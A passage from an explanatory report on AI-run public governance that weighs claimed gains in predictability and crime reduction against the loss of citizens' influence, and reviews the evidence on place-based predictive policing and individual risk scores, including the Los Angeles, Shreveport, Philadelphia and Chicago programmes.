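# AI in public governance: predictability and crime reduction weighed against human participation

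## What gains are claimed for AI-run government, and what would citizens give up?

Governments have used computers for decades to work out pensions, match tax returns and keep criminal records. Newer systems also do work that used to need an official's judgement, such as forecasting where crime will occur, ranking applicants, drafting documents, and recommending or issuing decisions. In AI-run governance, software makes or largely settles decisions in administration, policing or justice that officials used to make. Its supporters expect less crime, cheaper services and fewer bribes. Its critics fear for human participation, which includes all the ways people influence the state: voting, answering consultations, protesting, appealing, working as officials, and supplying the taxes and cooperation the state needs.

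No country is wholly governed by AI. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders conclude that people are so far governed "with AI" rather than by it. Private insurers use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment, even for people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. In 2023, a Colombian judge openly used AI in a ruling, and lawmakers in Brazil passed a law written entirely by AI.

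### The exchange as its critics describe it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power. They expect governments to hand work to AI for three reasons. First, a state that keeps relying on people may fall behind its rivals. Second, AI works around the clock, applies a policy more consistently than a staff of thousands and may cost less in the long run. Third, it offers rulers "greater predictability and control", because AI officials, as long as someone controls them, do not take bribes, build up their own power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

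Kulveit and colleagues think a state that had replaced much of its human staff with AI might give people lower crime, less low-level corruption, more tax revenue and more efficient public services. They call such benefits "enormous boons", but object that citizens might become less and less able to influence their government even if everything appeared to work well.

Critics rarely concede this much, and doing so makes their case harder to dismiss, because better software would not resolve their objection. But their concession doesn't show that the gains are real, and the paper describes a possible future without measuring crime or revenue in places that have tried any of these policies. Each gain still needs testing, and some may be smaller than the critics allow.

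### Governments that promise the gains

The UK government promises that AI will help reduce crime. In August 2025 its *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales that should "detect, track and predict" where knife crime will occur, and should be fully operational by 2030. Developers are to combine data from the police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. The map is part of a programme that aims to halve knife crime within a decade.

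The Home Office plans to spend £115 million over three years on AI and automation in all 43 police forces, according to *From local to national*, its January 2026 White Paper (a statement of planned policy) on police reform. A new national centre would start with paperwork such as case files, transcription and crime recording. The Home Office expects this to free 6 million police hours a year, the equivalent of 3,000 full-time staff. *Police Reform at a Glance*, from the London security think tank RUSI, describes the savings from AI as hypothetical. Even if the hours are freed, whether crime falls depends on what officers do with them.

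The United Arab Emirates promises that AI will make government faster and cheaper. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, at lower cost, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. By November the cabinet had approved a detailed strategy. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the strategy's targets include cutting the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent and training 80,000 federal employees in AI.

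In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with a human-looking avatar, as the minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and works by the state. He said that tenders would be 100 per cent free of corruption, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). Rama argues that Albania is "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and that software has no such ties.

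Diella began more modestly, as an assistant on a website for public services. According to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, it helps people apply online for documents they used to get quickly by bribing an official. Kulveit and colleagues write about this kind of low-level corruption. With rigged tenders, however, the people who stand to gain may also control the system. Prosecutors have since put the two heads of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of bid-rigging.

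The critics list higher tax revenue among the gains they concede to AI-run governance, but none of these announcements mentions it, and promoters have hardly claimed it so far.

### Predictable for whom?

The word "predictability" has two largely unrelated meanings. Predictability of government is how well people can foresee how the state will treat them, with similar cases decided similarly. Predictability of citizens is how well the state can foresee what people will do, including crime and protest.

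A system can make the state more predictable to citizens without making citizens more predictable to the state, or the reverse. If a program pays a child allowance by a published formula, any parent can work out the sum in advance, but the state learns nothing about what that parent will do next. If the British crime map succeeds, the police will know better where a stabbing is likely, but a teenager who lives there will know no more than before about whether an officer will stop him.

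Using AI to predict crime can make police action less predictable to citizens. The Spectator Australia's *The police won’t be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of a British plan to use predictive analytics to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls. A man can learn from a criminal code which acts will draw police attention, but he can't learn this from a list of fixed length, because his place on it depends on how his score compares with everyone else's. He could be added to the list without having changed his behaviour.

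Consistency does not guarantee that people can foresee a decision. A program may treat two identical applications the same way without either applicant being able to predict the outcome, because the factors behind a given AI decision are often unknowable, as Abiri (2024) points out in *Public Constitutional AI*.

Some politicians want the state's foresight for its own sake. The British Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has said she hopes to use AI to achieve in the criminal justice system what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham sought with his Panopticon, a prison in which guards could watch any inmate at any moment. *Artificial Intelligence, Crime and Prisons*, a hostile commentary in Savage Minds, quotes her wish that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state able to predict offences could also predict unrest and stop a protest before it put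 any pressure on the government.

### How people influence a state

Protest is only one of the ways people affect what the state does. Most of the others are so ordinary that people rarely think of them as influence.

- People vote and answer consultations. Voters remove a mayor who closed the swimming pool, or residents tell the council what they think of new parking charges.
- Officials use discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule applies to the case at hand. A benefits clerk accepts a form that came two days late because the applicant was in hospital. In graver cases a police officer refuses an order to fire on a crowd.
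- People appeal. A driver shows that the parking meter was broken and gets her money back.
- People protest. Parents march to the town hall against the closure of a school, and the council has to reckon with them before the next election.
- The state needs their taxes and cooperation. A shopkeeper declares his takings although no inspector is watching, and a neighbour gives the police a witness statement.

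Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, which citizens have through votes and public input, from implicit influence, which they have because the state relies on them. They suspect that implicit influence matters more, because a government that needs its citizens has a reason to keep them reasonably content. Abiri makes the related point that where people do not believe their rulers hold power rightfully, compliance becomes fragile and depends on constant surveillance and the threat of force.

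Software that removes a clerk's discretion stops the clerk from making exceptions in return for bribes, but also from making them to help patients, so the gains and losses are hard to separate. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on how often clerks used their discretion well, which differs a great deal from one country to another.

Some uses of AI may widen participation. A legislator who uses AI to digest ten thousand letters may listen to more people than one who can read only fifty. Schneier and Sanders describe Make.org, which runs large digital consultations on European policy, and the Scottish Parliament, which is paying for open tools for public deliberation. They think AI adds to the power of whoever uses it, so the outcome depends on whether that person wants to share power or gather it.

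### Advising, deciding and enforcing

How much citizens give up also depends on what the software is allowed to do. Software advises when an official receives its output and makes the decision. It decides when its output becomes the state's decision without an official's approval, and it enforces when it also carries that decision out. A camera system advises if it points a traffic warden to a badly parked car, and the driver can argue with the warden before any fine is issued. It decides if it issues the fine itself, and the driver can still contest the fine before paying it. It enforces if it also takes the money from her account, in which case the state already has her money when she begins to contest the fine.

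Much of the AI that British police are buying is meant to advise officers. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced the opening of the national centre in June 2026, with £75 million of its own funding. The announcement cites a kidnapping case in which AI went through 800 hours of footage in three hours. Trials in up to ten forces will test tools that sort and summarise digital evidence.

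The Emirati plan is harder to classify because official descriptions of AI's role differ. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", which covers advice, decision and enforcement. Mondal, in *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, quotes a fuller statement, in which AI can run a series of actions without human intervention but will also "support decisions". The slogan at an August workshop for federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The 50 per cent figure is therefore little guide to who will decide an Emirati citizen's case. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target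 is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Rama says that the Albanian government is not delegating final decisions to Diella, and that tenders will be wholly free of corruption. These claims conflict, because a person who makes the final decision can still take a bribe. Software can save police time on video footage just by giving advice. But by Rama's own reasoning about cousins, an incorruptible tender requires taking the decision away from people, which leaves the losing bidder with no official to question. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it has also left the decision to the software, which is why the definition of AI-run governance includes decisions that software "largely settles".

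### What would count as evidence that AI cut crime?

If Britain's map and its new centre are running in 2028 and knife crime is lower than in 2025, ministers will have weak grounds for crediting the technology, though they probably will. Knife crime was already down by 5 per cent, and knife homicides by nearly 20 per cent, when the Home Office published its plans. The government is also putting 13,000 more officers and support staff into neighbourhood policing and 40 more vans with live facial recognition on the streets. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the technology's effect from the effects of these measures, the weather, the economy and whatever started the earlier fall.

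Even if nothing else had changed, two further problems would remain. Police tend to try new tools where crime has just been unusually bad, and crime is likely to fall after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. Crime recording and classification are also among the first tasks that the British centre is to automate, so the number of recorded crimes could change simply because they are counted differently.

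A randomized trial avoids most of these problems by assigning the treatment at random. In a hypothetical city with 60 hot spots, small areas where crime is concentrated, researchers randomly choose 30 for patrols that follow an algorithm's forecast, while the other 30 carry on as usual. Each group had 1,000 burglaries in the year before. A year later, the forecast areas have 800 and the others 850. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the forecasts prevented 200 burglaries. The trial's estimate is only about 50, because the drop in the other areas shows that roughly 150 would have disappeared anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, so a mild winter or a new jobs scheme affects both.

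Such trials also have weaknesses. If a trial covers only a few areas, chance alone can produce a gap of 50 burglaries. If burglars simply move from the forecast areas to the others, which criminologists call displacement, the trial will overstate the benefit. If the forecast areas also get more patrol hours, the result may reflect the extra police. To test the algorithm, researchers have to give both groups the same hours and have human analysts choose where to patrol in the comparison group.

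Researchers can't measure citizens' loss of influence with a randomized trial, as they can the effect of police patrols on crime, because nobody can randomly assign whole countries to human or automated government. The evidence has to come from particular cases, from law, and from states that came to need their citizens less for reasons other than AI, and it will be weaker than the best evidence on crime.

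## Does sending police where an algorithm predicts crime reduce crime?

Place-based prediction uses software to forecast where and when crime will occur, as a sergeant does when sending an extra car to a street after a run of burglaries. According to *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, the idea arose around 2009 and spread quickly through US police departments. The best-known product came from PredPol, a company founded in 2012 and later renamed Geolitica. Its software divided a city into block-sized squares and listed the ones officers should visit on each shift.

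Predictive policing software only recommends where to send officers. Officers still choose what to do when they arrive, and residents can still complain about them. The software takes little influence away from people compared with other uses of AI in government, so the case for it depends mainly on whether it prevents crime.

### How the aftershock model ranks places

PredPol's founders borrowed their model from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake raises the risk of further ones nearby for a while, and a burglary seems to do something similar. The burglars may return to a street they now know, or a weak back gate may tempt somebody else. The model that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) describe in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* gives every square of 150 by 150 metres an expected number of crimes per day:

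expected crime = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω·exp(−ω × age)

The background rate, μ, is high in squares that have had many crimes over the past year. It represents lasting risks, such as a badly lit car park. The rest of the formula adds a temporary risk for each recent crime, where θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, ω sets how quickly the added risk fades, and age is the number of days since the crime.

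A hypothetical square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every fifty days, and had one theft two days ago and another ten days ago. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, the recent theft adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025, and the older one adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−1), or about 0.011. This brings the total rate to about 0.056 crimes a day. A second square has a background rate of 0.04 and no recent crime. It is twice as risky in the long run, but today it ranks below the first square. If neither square has another crime, the second will rank higher after about six days.

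Police records don't show which crimes set off others, so the software estimates this by alternating between two calculations. It starts with provisional values of μ, θ and ω and works out how likely each crime is to have had each possible origin. If a theft happened in the invented square today, the chance that it belonged to the background would be 36 per cent, that it followed from the theft two days ago 44 per cent, and that it followed from the older one 20 per cent. These are the three terms' shares of the total of 0.056. The software then uses these probabilities to recalculate μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the Los Angeles trial it did this at four every morning and put the 20 highest-ranked squares, or "boxes", on a map.

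### Why most boxes stay quiet

A box with an expected 0.056 crimes a day has an expected 0.028 per 12-hour shift, so the chance that a shift passes without any crime is exp(−0.028), or about 97 per cent. Officers who visit the box will nearly always find no crime, even if the forecast is exactly right.

A low hit rate doesn't prove that a forecast is bad, because it has to be compared with the base rate, the rate that randomly chosen squares would achieve. A square with a 3 per cent chance of crime per shift is a good place to patrol if most squares have a 0.2 per cent chance, but no better than most others if they also have a 3 per cent chance.

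In 2023 the American news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate of under half a per cent. The rate was not much higher in the Los Angeles trial that the company's founders present as a success. In one division, the software marked about 4,700 boxes over 117 days on which officers did not receive its map, and 46 crimes occurred inside them, or roughly one for every hundred boxes. Randomly placed boxes would have contained about a fifth as many crimes. The Plainfield figure shows that most visits to a box will be uneventful, but we would need the city's own base rate to tell whether the forecasts beat chance.

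### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Anyone who knows a city can predict crime better than chance, so Mohler and colleagues compared the software with police analysts, whose job is to study crime patterns. In Kent, in early 2013, the software and an analyst each marked 20 boxes per shift in two divisions, and nobody passed either set to officers. Because officers didn't see the predictions, they couldn't act on them and prevent the crimes, so the test measured only accuracy. The researchers made a similar comparison in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. The table gives the share of all target crimes that fell inside the boxes, and its last column shows the share that a plain map of the past week's crimes would have captured.

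| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Map of the past 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts, but the analysts were a weak benchmark. None of those whom Mohler and colleagues checked did significantly better than the weekly map, so chance could explain any difference. The analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day researching known offenders, and those in Los Angeles spent up to two hours on crime maps and recent reports.

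Mohler and colleagues tested whether the forecasts reduced crime in a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew about the difference. Officers spent whatever free time they had in the boxes marked on the map and used their own judgement there.

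The usually quoted 7.4 per cent fall in crime compares average levels of patrol in the algorithm's boxes with no patrol there at all, rather than algorithm days with analyst days. Mohler and colleagues looked at the algorithm's days and asked whether crime was lower when officers had spent more minutes in the boxes. They estimated one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. At average levels of patrol, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58.

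The time officers spent in the boxes depended largely on how many calls they had to answer and was not randomly assigned. On a day with a lot of crime, officers probably have more calls and less free time, so crime would be higher on days with less patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing. The 7.4 per cent may partly reflect this.

For the analysts' maps, the estimated benefit of patrol was about half as large and not significant. The trial doesn't establish that patrols worked better with the algorithm's maps, because the two estimates differ by only 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, and the standard error of that difference, the size of a typical chance fluctuation, is about 0.7. Crime totals were even closer. Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. A trial of this size could easily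 miss an advantage of a few per cent, but these totals give no sign of a large one.

Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. They disclosed these ties and published enough detail for others to check their claims, but a police chief deciding whether to buy the software would want a test by people with no stake in its sale.

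### What does the forecast add to an ordinary crime map?

Most large American police forces already use past records, without a forecasting model, to pick hot spots and concentrate officers there. The evidence for this practice, called hot spot policing, is much better than the evidence for PredPol. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 62 of the tests reported notable reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and it was smaller but still present in randomized trials.

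Braga and colleagues found that when police patrolled an area more, crime in the surrounding streets more often fell too than rose. Offenders may not know exactly where the extra patrols end. Displacement, in which offenders such as burglars move to nearby streets, does occur in some places, and the review cites a study that found a modest amount of it.

Forecasting software therefore has to do better than hot spot policing to be worth buying. Its selling point is that it follows risk from day to day, while ordinary hot spots stay fixed. In Los Angeles, however, the algorithm's boxes hardly moved. In Southwest division, 97 per cent of them were in the same place the next day, and 62 per cent were still there after thirty days. The analysts, who followed the latest crimes, kept only 27 per cent of their boxes from one day to the next and 3 per cent after a month. Much of the algorithm's advantage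 over the analysts may have come from returning to the same high-crime blocks regardless of the latest crimes, and hot spot policing already does roughly that.

Comparing the model with a map of the past year's crimes would have tested this, but Mohler and colleagues report results only for maps of the past three and seven days. They cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models beat long-term maps. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which adding information about places and residents improved forecasts, although data on past crimes alone still did "a really good job".

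In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared forecasts with ordinary hot spot policing. They randomly chose three of the six districts with the most property crime to receive forecasts, while the other three kept using ordinary hot spots. All six received overtime money for special operations, so the forecasts were supposed to be the only difference. RAND Corporation researchers found no significant difference in property crime, according to the US Department of Justice's research agency, NIJ, which paid for the study.

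For the first four months, two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander, had on average 35 per cent less property crime than the comparison districts. Then their officers put in less effort, and crime rose back to the comparison districts' level. The third forecast district, which ran its operations differently, saw no significant change at any point. The officers' effort explains this pattern better than the maps do, since crime rose while the districts were still receiving maps, but six districts are too few to be sure. RAND's researchers also suggested that the forecasts may have contained too little new information to change where police went.

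### What officers do in the box

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested police responses to crime forecasts rather than the forecasting software itself. It randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll-call. Another group also sent a marked police car to patrol those areas, and a third sent an unmarked car. The remaining five districts had no access to the forecasts and carried on as usual. The software, HunchLab, combined past crimes with data on factors such as housing, income and the distance to schools and bus stops.

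Only the marked cars showed any promise. Property crime in the areas they patrolled was 31 per cent lower than otherwise expected, but the result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 73 per cent less crime to 78 per cent more. Ratcliffe later told the National Academies workshop that the 31 per cent reduction amounted to about three fewer crimes in three months across three patrolled squares.

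The violent-crime phase was even less informative because the forecast areas in the five comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in total during its three months. Districts with marked cars had somewhat more violence than the comparison group, but Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

Even a clear success would not have shown how much the software contributed, because the comparison districts had neither forecasts nor a dedicated car. A car sent to the previous year's worst corners might have done just as well. The trial also put HunchLab at a disadvantage. The software had to pick three squares in every district, including quiet ones, and it shuffled its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that visiting the same place every day was boring.

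Later accounts tend to overstate these weak results. In *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe Philadelphia's 31 per cent as a significant effect, although the trial's own report does not. They collected 161 studies of place-based prediction, of which only 6 tested it on real streets, and 3 of those checked for displacement. The other 155 used historical data. Of these, 134 tested a specific forecasting method and 130 of them reported favourable results, but Lee and colleagues suspect that researchers rarely publish the failures.

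Five of the six field studies reported some success, but several tested approaches very different from software like PredPol's. One used hospital records to prevent violent injuries in Cardiff, and another concentrated police on Nashville roads with many crashes. The review also left out systems that rely on crime records alone, including the one tested in Los Angeles. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say that this kind of policing works.

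### Fewer crimes, but unequal arrests

The best evidence in favour of PredPol comes from a natural experiment. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which she agreed not to name. Its police used PredPol to choose 24 boxes on the map for each district and shift. In November 2019 they added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software considered, which changed the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer received them.

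This gave Jabri something close to an experiment. She could compare boxes that officers were told to visit with boxes that the same formula picked but officers never saw. Both kinds should have had similar underlying risk, and she adjusted for recent crime and for lasting differences between places.

She found about three fewer serious crimes per 1,000 boxes when officers received the list, a fall of roughly 30 per cent. Crime also fell by 19 per cent in the wider area covering each box and its eight neighbours, so offenders had apparently not moved to neighbouring boxes. Although the relative fall is large, the absolute effect is small. At 24 boxes a shift, a district would prevent about three serious crimes in the roughly six weeks of day shifts it needs to get through 1,000 boxes.

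Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went. She inferred that officers visited PredPol's boxes partly from a rise in reports of gunfire there, which is indirect evidence. Her study also does not compare PredPol with an ordinary hot spot map. It suggests that police reduce crime by visiting risky places, as research on hot spots had already shown, and that PredPol can find such places.

In the boxes that police received, arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Police also disproportionately arrested Black people in traffic incidents, where officers have a lot of discretion, although the evidence that the number of these arrests rose is weaker. In a revised version of the paper, Jabri (2023) suggests that officers already enforced the law unequally and did so even more once a place was on the list.

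An earlier analysis of the Los Angeles trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. This is compatible with Jabri's finding, because the Los Angeles analysis compared the algorithm with an analyst, while Jabri studied the effect of giving police a list rather than no list. An analyst's list might have produced the same inequality.

The same residents may get both the benefit and the harm of predictive policing, without having had a say in which areas the algorithm flags. A family in a flagged area is less likely to have its car stolen, but its teenage son may be more likely to be stopped by police while driving it.

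### When forecasts feed on their own results

Critics of predictive policing worry most about a feedback loop, in which police find more crime where a forecast sends them, and those records then raise the next forecast. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have ten crimes a week, of which residents report four. A patrol notices three more wherever it goes. Because of past patrols, the first neighbourhood starts with 60 crimes on record and the second with 40, so the police send their only patrol to the first. Its record now grows by seven a week and the other's by four. After ten weeks the totals are 130 and 80, although both neighbourhoods still have ten crimes a week.

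The feedback loop can also correct itself. Suppose the patrol deters so many offenders that the first neighbourhood records only two new crimes a week. After ten weeks, both neighbourhoods have 80 recorded crimes, and the forecast no longer ranks either one higher. Whether the loop reinforces or corrects itself depends on whether patrols mostly discover crime or mostly prevent it.

The effect of police presence on recorded crime differs by offence. Victims usually report a stolen car whether or not an officer is nearby, but drug possession rarely enters the records unless an officer finds it. Jabri's results are consistent with this, since serious crime fell in the boxes where the algorithm predicted crime, while traffic incidents seemed to rise. A forecast that uses only burglaries and car thefts is therefore less exposed to the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime than one that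 uses drug arrests. It is still biased, because people in some areas are less likely to report crimes. A simulation based on Bogotá found that forecasts marked too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, so residents there would have received too little protection.

Much of the concern goes back to a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied PredPol's method to drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it would repeatedly send police to poor and minority neighbourhoods. They did not test whether ordinary hot spot maps would do the same. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Baltimore, using real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols. A lone officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime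 there, two officers had 75 per cent, and so on. Each day's detected crimes, in some versions together with crimes that residents reported, went into the next day's forecast. They represented hot spot policing with smoothed maps of either the past month's crimes or at least a year's.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight versions of the simulation. In most versions it also treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally than the maps did. But it distributed police more and more unequally between individual neighbourhoods in all eight versions, while the one-month map did so in six and the long-term map in three. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six of the eight. A city that tried the software for a few months might be satisfied with the results and not notice these changes.

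The direction of the bias was also unexpected. In simulations, PredPol's method increasingly sent police to Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly drifted towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. Nobody can tell from the software alone which residents will see too many police, because that depends on the city and on which crimes officials include. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run such simulations before buying the software.

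In their simulation, however, patrols only discover crime and never prevent it. This assumption rules out the self-correcting version of the loop and probably exaggerates the drift for crimes such as burglary. The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials can't show whether forecasts drift in practice, because they lasted months and did not track how the forecasts changed over several years of use. Mohler and colleagues suggest that forecasting models should take account of where officers have been patrolling, to adjust for the patrols' effect on the records.

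The feedback problem also predates algorithms. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the alternative to an algorithm is a sergeant's hunch, which has its own biases and leaves no record. Outsiders can check an algorithm's choices if the police publish them. Otherwise, residents can't see the choices and no longer have a sergeant they can question about them.

### From PredPol to newer systems

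All these results come from software that police used between 2011 and 2020. Many of the early programmes have ended or changed, although participants at the National Academies workshop heard that forecasts are now a common part of everyday police systems. Newer systems can use much stronger models and, like the planned British crime map, far more data, so PredPol's results can't show how well they will predict.

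Adding other data to crime records doesn't always improve forecasts. Lee and colleagues found many studies that reported improvements, but in others, adding weather, hotel reviews or street images made no significant difference. Even a better forecast is of little use if officers are too busy to act on it, or lose interest after four months, as they did in Shreveport.

Britain has also chosen to target knife crime, which is much rarer in any one place than burglary or car theft. That makes it harder to forecast, and makes a change in it harder to detect. A simple trial needs roughly 350 crimes in its comparison group to have a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall. At the rate of violent crime in the forecast areas of Philadelphia's five comparison districts, a trial would take more than three and a half years to reach that number.

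## Does predicting which people will offend reduce crime?

Person-based prediction tries to forecast serious violence by scoring individuals on how likely they are to offend or become victims. Such violence is rare on any one street and rarer still in any one person's life. American courts and probation services have long used these scores on people already in the justice system, and in the 2010s some police forces began using them on people at liberty. Unlike a crime map, a risk score applies to an identifiable person, who bears the consequences if it is wrong.

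### How a risk score works

Developers of a risk score first choose an outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. They then use a statistical model to find which features tended to go with that outcome in old records of people whose later history is known. They test the model on records from a later period that were not used to build it, because a model can fit old data closely and still forecast badly. They rank people by estimated risk, and officials choose the cut-off for action, such as a police visit, a refusal of bail or an offer of help.

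Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used 20 years of Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to score each person's risk of being shot. The records gave more than 1,400 features per person, including age, past arrests, past injuries from crime, and the histories of others involved in the same incidents. Their model combines many small decision trees, but the 4,244 people it scored highest included only about 10 per cent more future victims than an ordinary linear regression identified.

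Heller and colleagues chose to predict who would become a shooting victim rather than who would be arrested for a shooting. Many shootings in Chicago never lead to an arrest, and arrests depend on whom the police suspect. A model that predicts arrests may therefore reflect police habits as well as offenders' behaviour, much as a crime map can reflect past patrols. Gunshot wounds are recorded more evenly. The model's scores did not overstate the average risk of Black men, although Black men are over-represented in police data. But the model could score only people with recent police contact, who included 78 per cent of the Black men who later became victims and half or fewer of the victims in other groups.

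### Why most of the people flagged are false alarms

A risk score can rank people well even when most of those it flags will not offend. Suppose a city scores 100,000 people, of whom 500 will commit a serious violent offence in the coming year. The tool flags 60 per cent of the future offenders and 5 per cent of everyone else, so a future offender is twelve times as likely to be flagged. It therefore flags 300 future offenders and 4,975 of the other 99,500 people, which means that only about 6 per cent of those flagged will commit the offence.

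The city could raise the cut-off. If the tool then flags 10 per cent of the future offenders and 0.2 per cent of everyone else, the list shrinks to about 250 people, of whom 50 will offend. Four in five names are still false alarms, and the list now misses 450 of the 500 offenders.

The same arithmetic applies to real risk scores. Of the 500 people whom Heller and colleagues' model ranked highest, almost 17 per cent became shooting victims within 18 months. That is 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan, and remarkably accurate for such a rare event, but about 83 per cent of the 500 were not shot in that time. The researchers think the model is accurate enough for choosing whom to offer social services, which people can decline if they don't need them, but see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using it to direct the police.

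### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people whom it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. RAND researchers evaluated this pilot of the Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the first version of the score counted only how many people arrested alongside the subject had later died by homicide, and how many of those people's own associates had. Recent links counted for more. Headquarters then reviewed the results by hand and left some high scorers off the list.

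The department would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one such link to a homicide victim but were not on the list, and gave more weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. Weighting reduced the group's effective sample size to about 273. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores. The researchers adjusted for that difference, but they could not adjust for anything missing from the police files.

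Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer homicides a month. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in one of the previous six months, they found falls at least as large, so the decline had begun before the list.

The only clear difference among the five outcomes was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. The estimate is based on nine listed people and five from the matched group, and its standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.2 to 6.7 times. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This may have solved some cases, but it would also produce more arrests among listed people who were no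 more violent than anyone else. Saunders and colleagues found no convincing sign that the list provoked violence, but could not rule it out.

The pilot was also a poor test of prevention. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers watched at the department's performance meetings did not mention the list. Most districts told officers to make contact with the people on it. Even preventing every homicide of someone on the list would have achieved little, because only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on it. People on the list died by homicide at 233 times the average Chicagoan's rate, but 99.3 per cent of them were not killed.

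Later versions apparently predicted better. The developers reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. But nobody evaluated versions two to five in use, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The programme had also grown from a short list to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the department scored everyone it had arrested in a four-year period. Under this rule, a driver arrested for speeding could have a score but a gunshot victim with no arrest record could not.

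The Inspector General found that the department had left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. Arrests raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted him. Someone who received a warning visit because of his score could face harsher charges at his next arrest. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, but few seem to have understood them. One district intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member, although the department's data put the share at 16 per cent.

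The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. The department had received $3.8 million in grants but had no plan to pay for the scores afterwards, and it had never obtained the model from the university that built it. The criticism may have contributed, but the department could hardly have continued without money or the model.

### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

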